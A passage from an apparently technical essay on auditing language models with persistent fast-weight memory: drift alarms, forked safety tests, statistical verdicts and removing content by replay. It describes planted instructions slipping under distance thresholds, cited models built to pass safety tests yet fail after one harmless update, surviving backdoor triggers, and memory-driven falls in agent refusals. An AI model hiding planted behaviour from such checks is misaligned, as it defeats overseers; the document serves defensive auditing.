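The output distance includes the effect of every layer, because it compares the model's predictions directly. The auditor forks both states, gives the copies the same *N* prompts, and averages the KL divergence between their probabilities for the next token:

D_out = (1/N) Σ KL(p_base(· | x_i) ‖ p_live(· | x_i))

For example, suppose the next token after a dangerous question is "No" with 90% probability in the baseline state and 80% in the live one, and "Yes" otherwise. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. Each prompt needs a new fork, since in most designs the prompt itself writes to the memory. Both copies also need the same attention cache, or the auditor will also measure the effect of the different caches.

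The result depends heavily on the prompts. Shin found that storing Qwen3.5-4B's state in 8 bits raised its prediction error on ordinary text by only 0.004 nats per token, but cut its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 60% to 34.5%. The text test covered 256 tokens, while the model wrote thousands to solve a problem, and rounding added new errors at each token. The difference between two snapshots doesn't add new errors at each token, so short prompts may be less misleading when comparing them. Even so, an auditor should include some prompts that need long answers.

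Perplexity is a poor substitute for a divergence because it can improve when a model breaks. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* reports a bug, found while preparing a 4-bit model, that made the serving software use the wrong scale for the gates. Fixing it worsened perplexity on long text from 6.86 to 10.84 but improved the score on a mathematics competition from 80.8% to 86.7%. A divergence rises whenever the predictions change, whether they get better or worse.

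Two memories can give the same output for every prompt and still differ after the next write. Suppose a two-layer memory multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. In copy A both weights are 1, and in copy B they are 10 and 0.1, so both copies return any input unchanged. Both then receive the same write, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 towards returning 2 for an input of 1. For that input, copy A now returns 1.02 and copy B returns 2.00.

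In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) use the same freedom to prove that no amount of testing from outside can guarantee how a model will behave after an update. They also trained language models that passed tests of privacy, safety and honesty, then misbehaved after one gradient step on harmless data. They built in this weakness deliberately. It is not known whether an attacker could create it just by feeding text to a fast-weight memory. In the small example, the raw distance between the copies is obvious, which is a good reason to measure it alongside the output distance.

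### Choosing the baseline

Evaluators often start from a fresh state, but using it as the baseline makes any long conversation look suspicious in designs where the memory starts at zero. The distance from a fresh state is then just the size of the memory, which can grow as the conversation continues. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) found in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* that the spread of values in a small Mamba-2 model's state nearly doubled between token 2,048, where its training texts ended, and token 8,192. Models trained this way can get worse at predicting text beyond their training length even when the text is ordinary.

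The size of the state is also an unreliable warning sign. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained the model a little more, starting each text from the final state of another. The model then handled long texts well, although its state was larger than before at almost every position. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) reports the opposite case in models that make predictions from tables of data. Forcing the state to stay the same size barely helped with long tables, and the state's direction still drifted further from what it had been at the training length, most of all in the deeper layers.

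A better baseline is a set of states that evaluators have tested, each produced by a harmless history about as long as the user's. The fresh state is still the right comparison for checking whether a reset worked.

An auditor could also compare each night's state with the previous night's, but this would show sudden changes and miss gradual ones, so the auditor also needs at least one fixed baseline. If a state moves 3% in the same direction every night, an alarm set at 5% never goes off, and after a month the state has moved 90%. Small changes of the same average size can also have very different cumulative effects. When Shin replaced 4-bit rounding of the state with random noise of the same average size, the damage to predictions was nine times as great. Rounding often returned the same stored value, while the noise kept accumulating.

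None of these baselines is good at catching a short planted instruction. Suppose two users' states each have size 10 and are at right angles, so the raw distance between them is 14.14. A planted write of size 1, at right angles to both, raises the distance only to 14.18. An auditor who suspects a particular document can run a much more sensitive test by replaying the user's history without it and comparing the result with the live state. This removes the ordinary differences between users and leaves the document's effect, including its influence on later writes.

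Buitrago Ruiz and Gu use a similar comparison to test how much a model still depends on earlier text. They remove everything before a chosen point and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. In a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, the opening tokens still had a strong effect thousands of tokens later, so an auditor can't assume that old text no longer affects the model's predictions.

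### Setting the alarm

An auditor can set the threshold from the distances that harmless states usually show. Suppose the auditor replays 999 reviewed, harmless histories and measures how far each resulting state is from the baseline. If the alarm goes off above the tenth-largest distance, a new harmless state from the same kind of use has a 10 in 1,000, or 1%, chance of triggering it. The auditor should build the baseline from other histories, because states that helped define it will look unusually close to it.

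Even a 1% false-alarm rate would give a service that checks 10,000 users every night about 100 false alarms a night. If the auditor set a separate 1% alarm for each of the illustrative model's 288 heads, a harmless state would trigger nearly three of them on average. It is better to divide each head's distance by its usual value and set a single threshold for the largest result.

The harmless histories should match the users' own histories in length, language and type of work. A hospital's states will look abnormal against a baseline built from software engineers' conversations. Reference states are easier to take from current users, but some of those states may already contain planted material, which would raise the threshold and help hide that material.

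The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that regulators require "drift bounds", which would automatically trigger a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its evaluated state. It doesn't specify how to measure that distance or how much to allow. The alarms described here could start such an evaluation, but an alarm only means that a state is unusual, and a state below the threshold could still be dangerous.

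### Comparing states by meaning

A distance gives the size of a change without describing it. If the auditor has a sparse autoencoder for the head, its dictionary can break the change down into atoms. The average state in the autoencoder's formula cancels out, leaving

ΔS ≈ Σ (a_i′ − a_i) w_i c_iᵀ

where a_i and a_i′ are the strengths of atom *i* in the baseline and live states. The auditor must use one fixed dictionary for both states. Young's separately trained dictionaries had almost no atoms in common, so using two would show differences even between identical states.

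Even a fixed dictionary can exaggerate a change. Young's autoencoder uses at most 32 atoms at a time, so an atom that slips from 32nd to 33rd place drops to zero. A general atom can also stop activating because a more specific one activates instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this feature absorption. The auditor should also measure how much of ΔS the atoms fail to explain. A dictionary trained on ordinary web text may have no atom for a planted instruction, so an unusually large remainder is worth investigating.

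The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests going further with what it calls differential interpretability, for example by checking whether a feature that matters for safety survived "the last million updates". The essay compares ordinary evaluation to a driving test for a car that later rebuilds its own engine, and interpretability to checking that the brakes are still connected. If researchers knew the 50 features that make a model refuse harmful requests, a program could check them after every batch of updates and might detect a weakening mechanism before the model failed any test.

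The essay says the tools for this don't exist yet, and it gives no experimental evidence that structural changes appear before behavioural ones. The plan also depends on a complete list of features, since a new pathway could bypass a refusal mechanism that is still intact.

In most fast-weight designs, the slow weights don't change, so the mechanisms that training built into them remain, but the state could still stop the model from using them. An auditor would therefore give forks of both states the same harmful requests, compare how strongly the refusal features respond, and suppress those features to see whether refusals fall by the same amount in each. In-place test-time training is closer to the essay's case, because it rewrites trained matrices that may contain part of the mechanism.

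### Describing what changed between two models

Model diffing is a growing set of methods for describing how fine-tuning changed a model. One common tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a shared dictionary for both versions of the model, so that atoms used mainly by one version indicate a difference. Ordinary crosscoders work poorly when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changes the training to favour directions that differ between the two versions when they are given the same text.

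Researchers tested the method on 10 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and deliberately planted behaviours, such as belief in false facts or broader misalignment. It found directions that caused these behaviours and beat other methods based on sparse autoencoders. But it only matched methods that don't use them, so training a sparse autoencoder may not be worth the effort. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* likewise reports that differences between two models' internal values can reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning.

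Other methods need only the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens across many texts, then ranks the tokens most characteristic of the fine-tuned version. It can also group these tokens so that unrelated effects of the same fine-tuning appear separately. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences in plain words, then judged the descriptions by whether they held more generally and how interesting and abstract they were. An improved version of this approach did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and usually found more abstract differences.

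*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) works in the other direction, adding understandable components to the original model and measuring how much of the fine-tuned model's performance they recover. If much of it is still missing, the explanation is incomplete. An auditor with a write log could similarly add suspicious writes to a baseline state and check how much of the output distance they account for.

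Nobody appears to have used any of these methods to compare two fast-weight states. Comparing states should be easier than comparing models in one respect. If the checkpoint, prompt and attention cache are the same, all internal values are identical up to the first fast-weight layer, so any later difference comes from the state. Methods that use only outputs would need little change, because the auditor could treat the baseline copy as the original model and the live copy as the fine-tuned one.

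Finding the dangerous difference would probably be harder. Kassem and colleagues' test models each had a planted behaviour to find, while an office assistant's memory might differ from the baseline in thousands of harmless ways, such as customers' names or a preferred date format. These could easily top a ranked list of differences. Training a new crosscoder for each of 10,000 users would also be unrealistically expensive. It would be more practical to calculate each state's distance from the baseline and use a language model to describe the few that trigger an alarm.

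## Testing the model in its adapted state

A model whose state sets off a drift alarm may still be safe, so the auditor has to test it. The auditor should put the evaluators' original questions to a fork, a copy of the running state that can be discarded afterwards. Most fast-weight designs write whatever they read, so asking the live model would fill the model's memory for that user with harmful requests.

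### Making the copy

The auditor pauses the model between two tokens, saves a snapshot and loads it into a copy of the model. The copy answers one test item, then the auditor records the answer and deletes the copy. The next item starts from the same snapshot. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) used a similar method in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*. They paused models at intervals during streams of 128,000 tokens and measured how well the models predicted passages from books. After each measurement they restored the weights and the attention cache, so the tests had no effect on the rest of the stream.

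Like a replay, a fork needs more than the fast-weight matrices. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026) includes the attention cache and the recent inputs to the convolutions in each request's state, so the auditor has to copy those too.

The fork also has to be a deep copy, which duplicates the numbers themselves. A shallow copy duplicates only their addresses in memory, so the copy and the original share one set of matrices. Serving software updates fast-weight states in place and cannot roll them back, as PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025) explains. With a shallow copy, the first test item therefore alters the original, and the second starts from the altered state. Young made a deep copy for each condition of the WriteSAE experiments for this reason. *How to cache common instruction prompt*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, gives the same warning to users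 of the Transformers library. According to LMSYS, SGLang already makes a private copy before a request changes a shared saved state, so large operators may have most of the software they need.

An auditor can detect a faulty copy by hashing the saved snapshot before and after the test suite. The auditor can also repeat the first item at the end, which should give the same answer if the random seed and batch size haven't changed.

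A fork copies the model's memory but not the outside world, so a fork of an assistant that can send email can send real email. The auditor should therefore replace such tools with simulated ones. The fork also contains the user's private data, which is a good reason to delete it promptly and keep only the answers and the snapshot's hash.

### Whether the fork keeps writing

Suppose a safety suite has 500 items of 400 tokens each, including the answers. If the auditor runs them all on one fork with writes on, the fork takes in 200,000 tokens, as much as the office assistant in the earlier example reads in ten days. The last items then test a model that has already taken in nearly 200,000 tokens of harmful requests and its own replies.

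The order of the items can also affect the result. *Back to the Source* (2022) examined Tent, which adapts image classifiers during use and keeps its updates from one batch to the next. Tent failed when the images arrived one at a time or when their categories weren't mixed.

Turning writes off prevents this contamination but breaks most models. In the largest Qwen3.8 model, 69 of the 92 layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which take in a question by writing it to memory. Without writes, those layers would keep the user's old material but almost nothing of the question, so the auditor would not be testing the model as people use it. The Qualcomm memory described earlier is an exception, because its writes are normally off while the model answers questions.

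For most models, the auditor should leave writes on and use a new fork for each item. If a danger builds up over several turns, the auditor should treat the whole conversation as one item and run it on one fork.

A short test item may not trigger any writes, even when writes are enabled. The models of Cai and colleagues write once every 4,096 tokens, so a 400-token item would usually end before the next write. *Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the ordered updates that precede each scored answer. It tests this on a 760-million-parameter memory model in which four groups of layers update at different intervals. Swapping the two longest intervals between groups changed the updates before the answer on only 1 of 1,954 questions in a social reasoning benchmark. The benchmark therefore couldn't have shown an accuracy difference of more than about 0.05 percentage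 points.

On a retrieval test with 6,000 questions, Zhao and colleagues tried all 24 ways of assigning the same four intervals to the four groups. Accuracy ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%, even though the total number of updates stayed the same. The test software should therefore use the same chunk sizes and update schedule as the live service.

If a model can still read with writes off, running a failed item with writes on and then off can help explain the failure. Luo and colleagues fed a model recorded text of very poor quality. Reading it without updating raised the model's prediction error on real books by 1.61 nats compared with a control, and keeping the updates added another 2.27, so more of the damage came from the writes than from the text in the attention cache.

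### Safety behaviour after updates

The experiments by Bakman and colleagues on models with a hidden weakness also included ordinary models, which were much more stable. They took one gradient step on harmless examples and then gave the models AdvBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Model | Safe answers before the update | After a step on general instructions | After a step on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
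| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, made fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |

The fragile model failed after one kind of harmless text but mostly passed after another. An auditor could look for this weakness by having several forks each read a few pages of different ordinary text before the safety questions. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such extreme fragility ever arises by accident.

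More training on harmless material can do more damage to a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although less than harmful data did. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found that brief updates at inference can also weaken refusals.

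A model's safety can change without any update to its weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent whose refusal rate fell by 45% after it had accumulated a memory of past work. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to agents' prompts, and some models then refused more often and others less often. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all answers were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation. The simulated users were trying to cause failures, so the length of the conversation may not be the only reason for the drop.

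Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence on fast weights in non-adversarial use, although they measured text prediction, not safety. Their models learned from text as they generated it. By the end of the stream, keeping those updates had raised the error on real books by 3.01 nats in a model labelled 125M, 6.00 in a 760M model and 0.40 in a 3B model. An increase of 3.01 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a twentieth of the probability it gave before. Models that kept their updates and models that discarded them had similar error for roughly the first 16,000 tokens, so a short test would have missed the problem.

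The damage came from a loop in which each update slightly worsened the text that the model learned from next. When an unchanged copy of the model supplied the text instead, over 98% of the extra error disappeared in the two smaller models, so learning from generated text was not enough to cause the damage.

Luo and colleagues reduced the damage by testing each proposed update on a temporary copy of the model and keeping it only if performance on independent material did not fall. They tried this with agents doing simulated household tasks. At each of two update sizes, two of the three agents that kept every update completed none of 134 new tasks. Agents that used the test completed 88 to 94% of the tasks.

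None of these experiments measured refusals by a model with a Gated DeltaNet memory after weeks of ordinary use, which is what an auditor of a Qwen-based assistant would most want to know. For now, the auditor has to measure this using the operator's memory states.

### Choosing which states to test

Running 500 items on the states of 10,000 users would take 5 million test conversations. An auditor who can afford to test 500 states might divide them like this:

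| States | Number | Reason to include them |
|---|---|---|
| Random users | 300 | To estimate how common failures are |
| Longest time or most tokens since a reset | 80 | Some failures appear only after long use |
| Specialised topics, such as medicine or computer security | 60 | A random sample may contain very few |
| Above the drift alarm | 60 | Unusual states may behave unusually |

Only the random group supports an estimate for the whole service. If 1% of all states would fail the suite, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random states is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A clean result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, the upper limit after *n* clean states is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean states.

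For a service with 10,000 users, a 1% failure rate means 100 people with an unsafe assistant. The limit also applies only to histories like those in the sample. If the operator later signs up its first hospital, the 300 clean states provide almost no evidence about the hospital's assistants.

The rule also assumes independent samples, so 300 snapshots from 30 users don't count as 300. In one test, Luo and colleagues measured how much learning from passages late in 24 generated sequences hurt the model. The median harm was nearly zero, but 12 of the 72 measurements were above 0.5 nats, and all 12 came from the same four sequences. An auditor who picked five of the 24 sequences at random would have a 36% chance of missing all four. Taking more snapshots from the same five wouldn't help much, because a sequence's problems tended to persist once they had started.

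For agents, the auditor should also look for long stretches of work without outside input. When Luo and colleagues replaced 33 of a stream's 105 generated chunks with real text at even intervals, about 6% of the harm remained, compared with about 60% when the same amount of real text came in bursts. An agent that works alone all night may therefore be at greater risk than one that reads a customer's message every few minutes, even if both have processed the same number of tokens.

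Testing the states that exceed the drift alarm's threshold can't replace testing the random sample. In the same experiments, models that learned from text written by an unchanged copy moved further from their initial weights than models in the damaging loop, but showed very little harm.

The auditor should also choose test items that the model has not processed before. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) freezes an agent's learned memory after, for example, the 30th of 40 database tasks and tests it only on the last ten. It also compares the full memory with a version that lacks a single entry, to show whether that entry does harm.

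### Labelling only the answers that differ

Someone has to decide whether each answer in these tests is right, and that is often the most expensive part. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, reduces the work by comparing an old and a new model on the same inputs. If both give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so that input cannot change the difference between their error rates. In symbols,

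Δ = E[D·A], so |Δ| ≤ ρ

Here Δ is the new model's error rate minus the old one's. *D* is 1 if only the new model is wrong on an input, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. *A* is 1 if their answers differ and 0 if they match, and ρ is the share of inputs on which they differ.

If the models agree on 97% of 10,000 items, people need to label only the other 300. Suppose the new model alone is wrong on 90 of those, the old model alone is wrong on 60, and both are wrong in different ways on 150. The error rate has then risen by 30 in 10,000, or 0.3 percentage points. Even without labels, the auditor would know the error rate couldn't have changed by more than 3 percentage points on these 10,000 items.

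Balachandran's procedure, DISCERN, first sets a tolerance for Δ, such as a rise of 1 point. It then counts disagreements on unlabelled inputs and passes the new model without labels if the disagreement rate is clearly below the tolerance. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements. If each disagreement has a one in four chance of being selected, each labelled case counts four times. The procedure passes the new model once the upper confidence limit for Δ falls below the tolerance, and raises an alarm once the lower limit rises above zero.

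At a 5% error level, the chance that DISCERN ever gives a false verdict is at most 5%, even if the operator checks the result after every input and stops at the first verdict. An ordinary fixed-size test loses its guarantee under such checking. Another AI model can help choose which disagreements to label. Bad choices waste labels, but the guarantee still holds as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being selected. The guarantee also requires that the choice not depend on the correct answer, so it no longer applies if staff label a case because a user complained about it.

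Balachandran tested the procedure, DISCERN, on 785 pairs of models. Most were pairs of small classifiers, and 70 were pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main set of 4,290 simulated audits, the confidence interval excluded the true difference once. DISCERN detected 651 of 660 updates that lowered accuracy by at least 2 points and raised no false alarms. At a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the acceptable updates passed without any labels. Acceptable updates with more than 1% disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every input.

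These experiments did not include fast weights, but the method suits forks fairly well. The method compares two fixed models, which the auditor can get by starting every item from the same two snapshots, one of the baseline and one of the live state. The inputs also need to come from a stable source. When Balachandran changed them in sudden bursts, the interval missed the true value in 15.9% of audits. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced the misses to 6.5% of these shorter windows.

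Free text is a bigger obstacle because two chat answers rarely match word for word, so almost every item would count as a disagreement. The guarantee also doesn't cover answers that a judge scores for quality. An auditor could first sort the answers into "refused" and "complied", but two "complied" answers would then count as agreement even if one gave much more dangerous help. Multiple-choice questions about safety would fit the method better.

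DISCERN tests only whether the new model is worse on average. It doesn't register a problem if the baseline and the live state both comply with the same harmful request. Like the read-weighted distance, it can also miss a planted instruction with a rare trigger. Separate verdicts for different topics help somewhat. In 72 audits with the inputs divided into eight groups, the procedure found 89% of the groups in which an update had done damage.

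### An error budget for repeated tests

A persistent memory needs repeated testing, and each test can give a wrong result. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a state that should fail. If the operator runs 20 independent tests on states that should all fail, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Similarly, if the operator retests one bad state every night, it will probably pass at least once within three weeks.

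The auditor can prevent this by setting a total error budget in advance and dividing it between the tests. If the budget is 5% for 20 tests, each test can have a 0.25% chance of a false pass. To rule out a 1% failure rate at that level, a test needs about 600 clean states instead of 300.

If nobody knows how many tests there will be, the allowance can shrink with each one. Balachandran suggests making it proportional to 1/k² for the *k*-th test. An allowance of 3.04%/k² keeps the total below 5% however long the testing goes on:

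| Test | Allowed chance of a false pass | Clean states needed to rule out a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 348 |
| 20th | 0.0076% | 944 |
| 365th | 0.000023% | 1,522 |

After a year of nightly tests, each test needs a little over four times as many states as the first. The budget still works even if earlier results influence what the operator tests next, as long as each test uses new data.

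These tests need a fixed baseline for the same reason that drift alarms do. If the auditor compares each month's state only with the previous month's and allows a loss of 1 point each time, the model can lose almost 12 points in a year while correctly passing every monthly test under that rule. The drawback is that people have to label more answers as the live state moves away from the baseline.

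## Removing content from the state

When a copy of a live state fails its tests, the operator has to remove the cause from the original. Telling the model to forget it doesn't work well. Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, gave invented administrative records to Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that mixes fast-weight layers with attention, then told it to forget a code from one record. The model still gave the exact code in 33 of 40 conversations. The instruction is more text, so it causes more writes without undoing the earlier ones.

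The stronger remedies differ in how much else they throw away:

| Remedy | What the user loses | What the operator needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Everything since the last reset | The initial state | Nobody knows what went wrong, or no log exists |
| Return to a snapshot | Everything after the snapshot | A snapshot from before the problem | The operator knows when the trouble began but not what caused it |
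| Replay without the input | That input | An earlier snapshot and the later inputs | The operator knows which input to remove |
| Subtraction of a write | That input, in principle | The keys and gates of all later writes | Soon after the write, as a stopgap |

### Reset, rollback and replay

A reset works only if it covers all the state the model carries forward. Ramesh set all of Kimi Linear's fast-weight matrices to zero but kept the attention cache and the recent inputs to the convolutions. The model's top answer was still the code it was supposed to forget, and the code's first token had a probability of 88%. *Delta N-gram* (2026), which describes a memory that stores changes to a fixed table, reports that two versions of the software that reads the memory gave slightly different numbers even when the memory was empty. An operator should therefore use the same software when comparing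 a reset state with an empty one.

Some programs can already return to a snapshot. According to *Tandem* (2026), llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal devices, saves the fast-weight state at the boundaries of user messages. If a new prompt diverges from the old text, llama.cpp restores the latest state saved before that point and reprocesses the rest. For a longer-lived memory, the operator can find the last good snapshot by repeating the failed test question on forks of old snapshots, halving the range each time. Searching 30 nightly snapshots this way takes at most five tests, provided that the failure persists once it has started.

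Of the removal methods, replay preserves the most other content. The operator loads a snapshot from before the unwanted input, skips that input, and runs the model on everything that came after it. Ramesh calls the result the never-stored state. In all 80 conversations tested, replay produced the same memory arrays and the same scores for every possible next token as a separate run that had never included the record. In the 40 conversations used for the main comparison, the model also answered all 120 questions about other records correctly after replay.

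An operator can correct an input in the same way, by replaying with the corrected text. In one of Ramesh's tests, the record listed "Breast cancer", and after the replay the model answered "Benign breast lump". In each of twelve such tests, the model gave only the new value.

The operator first has to know which input to leave out. If the content is recognisable, the simplest method is to search the log. *DeltaTrace* (2026) offers another method, which traces an output back through the values, keys and gates of Gated DeltaNet layers and scores each input token's influence on it.

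### Subtracting one write

Each write adds a known matrix to the state, but subtracting that matrix later can introduce a new error. In the earlier example with two keys, the delta rule stored 1 under (1, 0), then 0 under (0.6, 0.8), and the state ended at (0.64, −0.48). Suppose the user now asks the operator to delete the 1. Subtracting the (1, 0) that its write added leaves (−0.36, −0.48), so a read with (0.6, 0.8) returns −0.6 instead of 0. If the 1 had never been stored, the state would be (0, 0), because storing 0 in an empty memory changes nothing.

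The mistake is to subtract the write as it was when it entered the memory. Under the gated delta rule, each later token multiplies all the old content by the matrix

A_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

As in Young's formula for the effect of an extra write, the later writes cancel when a run without the new content of step *s*, β_s k_s v_sᵀ, is subtracted from a run with it. After step *T*, the difference is

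D_T = A_T A_{T−1} ⋯ A_{s+1} β_s k_s v_sᵀ

This is the amount to subtract. In the example, α and β are 1 and the later key is (0.6, 0.8), so the matrix *A* for that step has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplying *A* by (1, 0) gives (0.64, −0.48), which is the whole state, so subtracting it leaves (0, 0), as it should.

With the Hebbian sum, every *A* is the identity matrix, so subtracting the original write is correct. With Mamba-2, each *A* only shrinks old content, so the operator can keep a running total of the decay. The delta rule also mixes directions, so the operator needs every later key and gate, in order.

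A write log can lead to the same mistake if it stores corrections, as Liou and colleagues' does. In the example, the log holds a correction of −0.6 for the later write. If the operator deletes the record of the 1 and adds up what remains, the result is again (−0.36, −0.48), because the −0.6 cancelled the effect of the 1. The operator has to recompute the corrections from the intended values. One of Zhang and colleagues' update rules complicates removal further because each write reuses a window of recent key-value pairs, so removing a single token means removing its part in several writes.

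### Effects on later writes

The derivation assumes that both runs have the same later keys, values and gates. That holds in a model's first layer if its inputs don't depend on earlier text. Deeper layers receive the output of layers that have already read from memory, so an early item can change what they write later. Ramesh gives the example of a doctor who mentions a provisional diagnosis of pneumonia and then asks for a summary of the case. The model processes the request with pneumonia in its memory, and the summary it produces causes further writes.

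Let a plus sign mark the run with the item and a minus sign the run without it, and let b_t stand for the new content β_t k_t v_tᵀ. Each later step then adds an extra difference, which Ramesh calls forcing:

F_t = (A_t⁺ − A_t⁻) S⁻_{t−1} + (b_t⁺ − b_t⁻)

Ramesh proves that subtracting D_T gives the never-stored state only if these extra differences, carried forward to the present, add up to zero. In the example, suppose the model stored 0 under (0.6, 0.8) only because it had seen the 1, and would otherwise have stored 0.5. The never-stored state is then (0.3, 0.4). Subtraction still gives (0, 0), because the log doesn't contain the value the model would have written.

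In Kimi Linear, these extra differences accounted for nearly all of the error in long conversations. After another 4,096 tokens, Ramesh compared the state with the one the model would have had if the content had never been stored, and expressed the difference as a percentage of that second state's size. The median difference was 4.5% if the operator did nothing, 4.4% after subtracting the transformed write, and 27.5% after subtracting the original write. Rerunning the first half of the later text and using subtraction for the rest still left 56% of the original difference. Subtraction was also slower than rerunning the model, taking 9.4 milliseconds per later token compared with 1.3.

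Subtraction hid the code much better. Ramesh simulated an attacker who already suspects a particular code and checks the probability the model assigns to it in three prompts. In the table, AUC is the chance that a conversation containing the code scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Remedy | Exact code given, out of 40 | AUC | Flagged by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
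| None | 40 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Instruction to forget | 33 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Hiding the record's attention cache entries | 0 | 0.740 | 30% |
| Hiding the entries and subtracting the transformed write | 0 | 0.519 | 7.5% |
| Replay without the record | 0 | 0.500 | 7.5% |

The attack also flagged 7.5% of conversations that had never contained the code, so the last two remedies reduced its detection rate to its false-alarm rate. These conversations continued for only 128 or 1,024 tokens after the record. The result supports subtraction as a quick way to limit a leak, but the edited state still differed from one that had never stored the code, and a different attack might detect the difference.

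Ramesh found the same mismatch between subtraction and replay in Qwen3.5-4B, Mamba-2, RWKV-7 and Falcon-H1. The proof doesn't cover memories that are multi-layer networks, as in some test-time training designs. In these memories, each later gradient depends on the current weights in a more complicated way, so no fixed series of matrices describes how later updates change an old write. If the design uses momentum, the momentum buffer also holds part of the removed item, and later updates would write it back.

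### Erasing an atom

Young tried removing a learned pattern from the memory instead of an input. The pattern was one WriteSAE atom in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, and Young removed its contribution at 150 positions where the atom was active. The log probability of the token it most affected fell by a median of 0.116 nats, which would lower a token's probability from 50% to about 45%. Writing the same pattern at 150 positions where the atom was normally inactive had no significant effect, even at four times its usual strength.

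The experiment shows that removing one component of a write can weaken a particular prediction, but not that it can remove a fact. The token remained nearly as likely as before, and Young did not compare the edited state with one that had never contained the pattern. Young also intervened at the positions where the atom was active, whereas an operator usually learns of a problem thousands of writes later. Most unwanted content would involve many atoms, and Young leaves erasing several at once as an open problem. Erasing an atom for proper names could also affect names the user wants to keep.

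### A test for successful removal

Any method that takes less compute than a full replay should be judged against the never-stored state. An auditor can build that state by replay for a sample of deletions, preferably twice under different server loads to measure how much rounding alone changes the result. The edited state should differ from a replayed state no more than the two replayed states differ from each other. The comparison has to include the attention cache and the convolution inputs, and the model should answer questions about other material the same way with either state. Doing this for every deletion would be pointless, because an operator who has built the never-stored state can simply use it. Replays that take less compute need the same check, because, as Wang and Wang point out, replaying only the most recent stretch of text changes a model's output on long contexts.

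Testing the model's answers can't replace comparing its states. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any model there is another with the same outputs whose hidden layers still contain all the original's knowledge. The proof concerns trained networks, but a fast-weight memory can likewise hold content under a key that no test question matches.

Two results from another paper by Ramesh, *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026), are useful to an auditor who can examine only outputs. Ramesh added a memory with separately deletable entries to Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. In a pilot on long chat histories, deletion made the removed answer 1.75 nats less likely than if the model had never stored it. An attacker could look for such unusually low probabilities, so the auditor should check whether the answer's probability is too low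 as well as too high. The auditor should also test each record separately. When Ramesh pooled the scores for 16 records, an attack had an AUC of only 0.517, but the AUC was above 0.5 for every individual record, with a median of about 0.67.

### What replay leaves behind

Even an exact replay removes only what the operator leaves out. If a user pastes a password and the assistant repeats it an hour later, replaying the assistant's recorded reply puts the password back into memory. The operator could have the model write new replies, but the user's next messages would then respond to things the assistant no longer said. It is more practical to search the log for copies and leave those out too. Paraphrases and conclusions drawn from the deleted text are harder to find.

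Planted content has the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which 1% of the images carried a hidden trigger, then assumed the defender had found a tenth of those images. After retraining without that tenth, the trigger still worked 76 to 100% of the time, because the model learned it from the remaining poisoned images. Similarly, if an attacker has planted an instruction in ten documents and the operator finds one, a perfect replay without that document may change very little.

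An operator who replays a memory to remove an input should also replace every snapshot taken after that input, because the difference between the old and new snapshots could reveal it. In another of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with only the new model could not tell which records had been deleted, but with both the old and new models, the attacker could identify a single deleted record almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998).

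A different architecture could avoid much of this work. *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes a model that encodes each block of text without looking at any other block. Deleting a block leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded that block. At up to 1.5 billion parameters, the model's perplexity ranged from 4.7% better to 2.8% worse than a comparable transformer's. It was 7 to 9% worse than that of a transformer with rotary position encoding, the usual choice today. The memory also grows with the text, so it lacks the fixed size that makes fast weights attractive.

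### After consolidation

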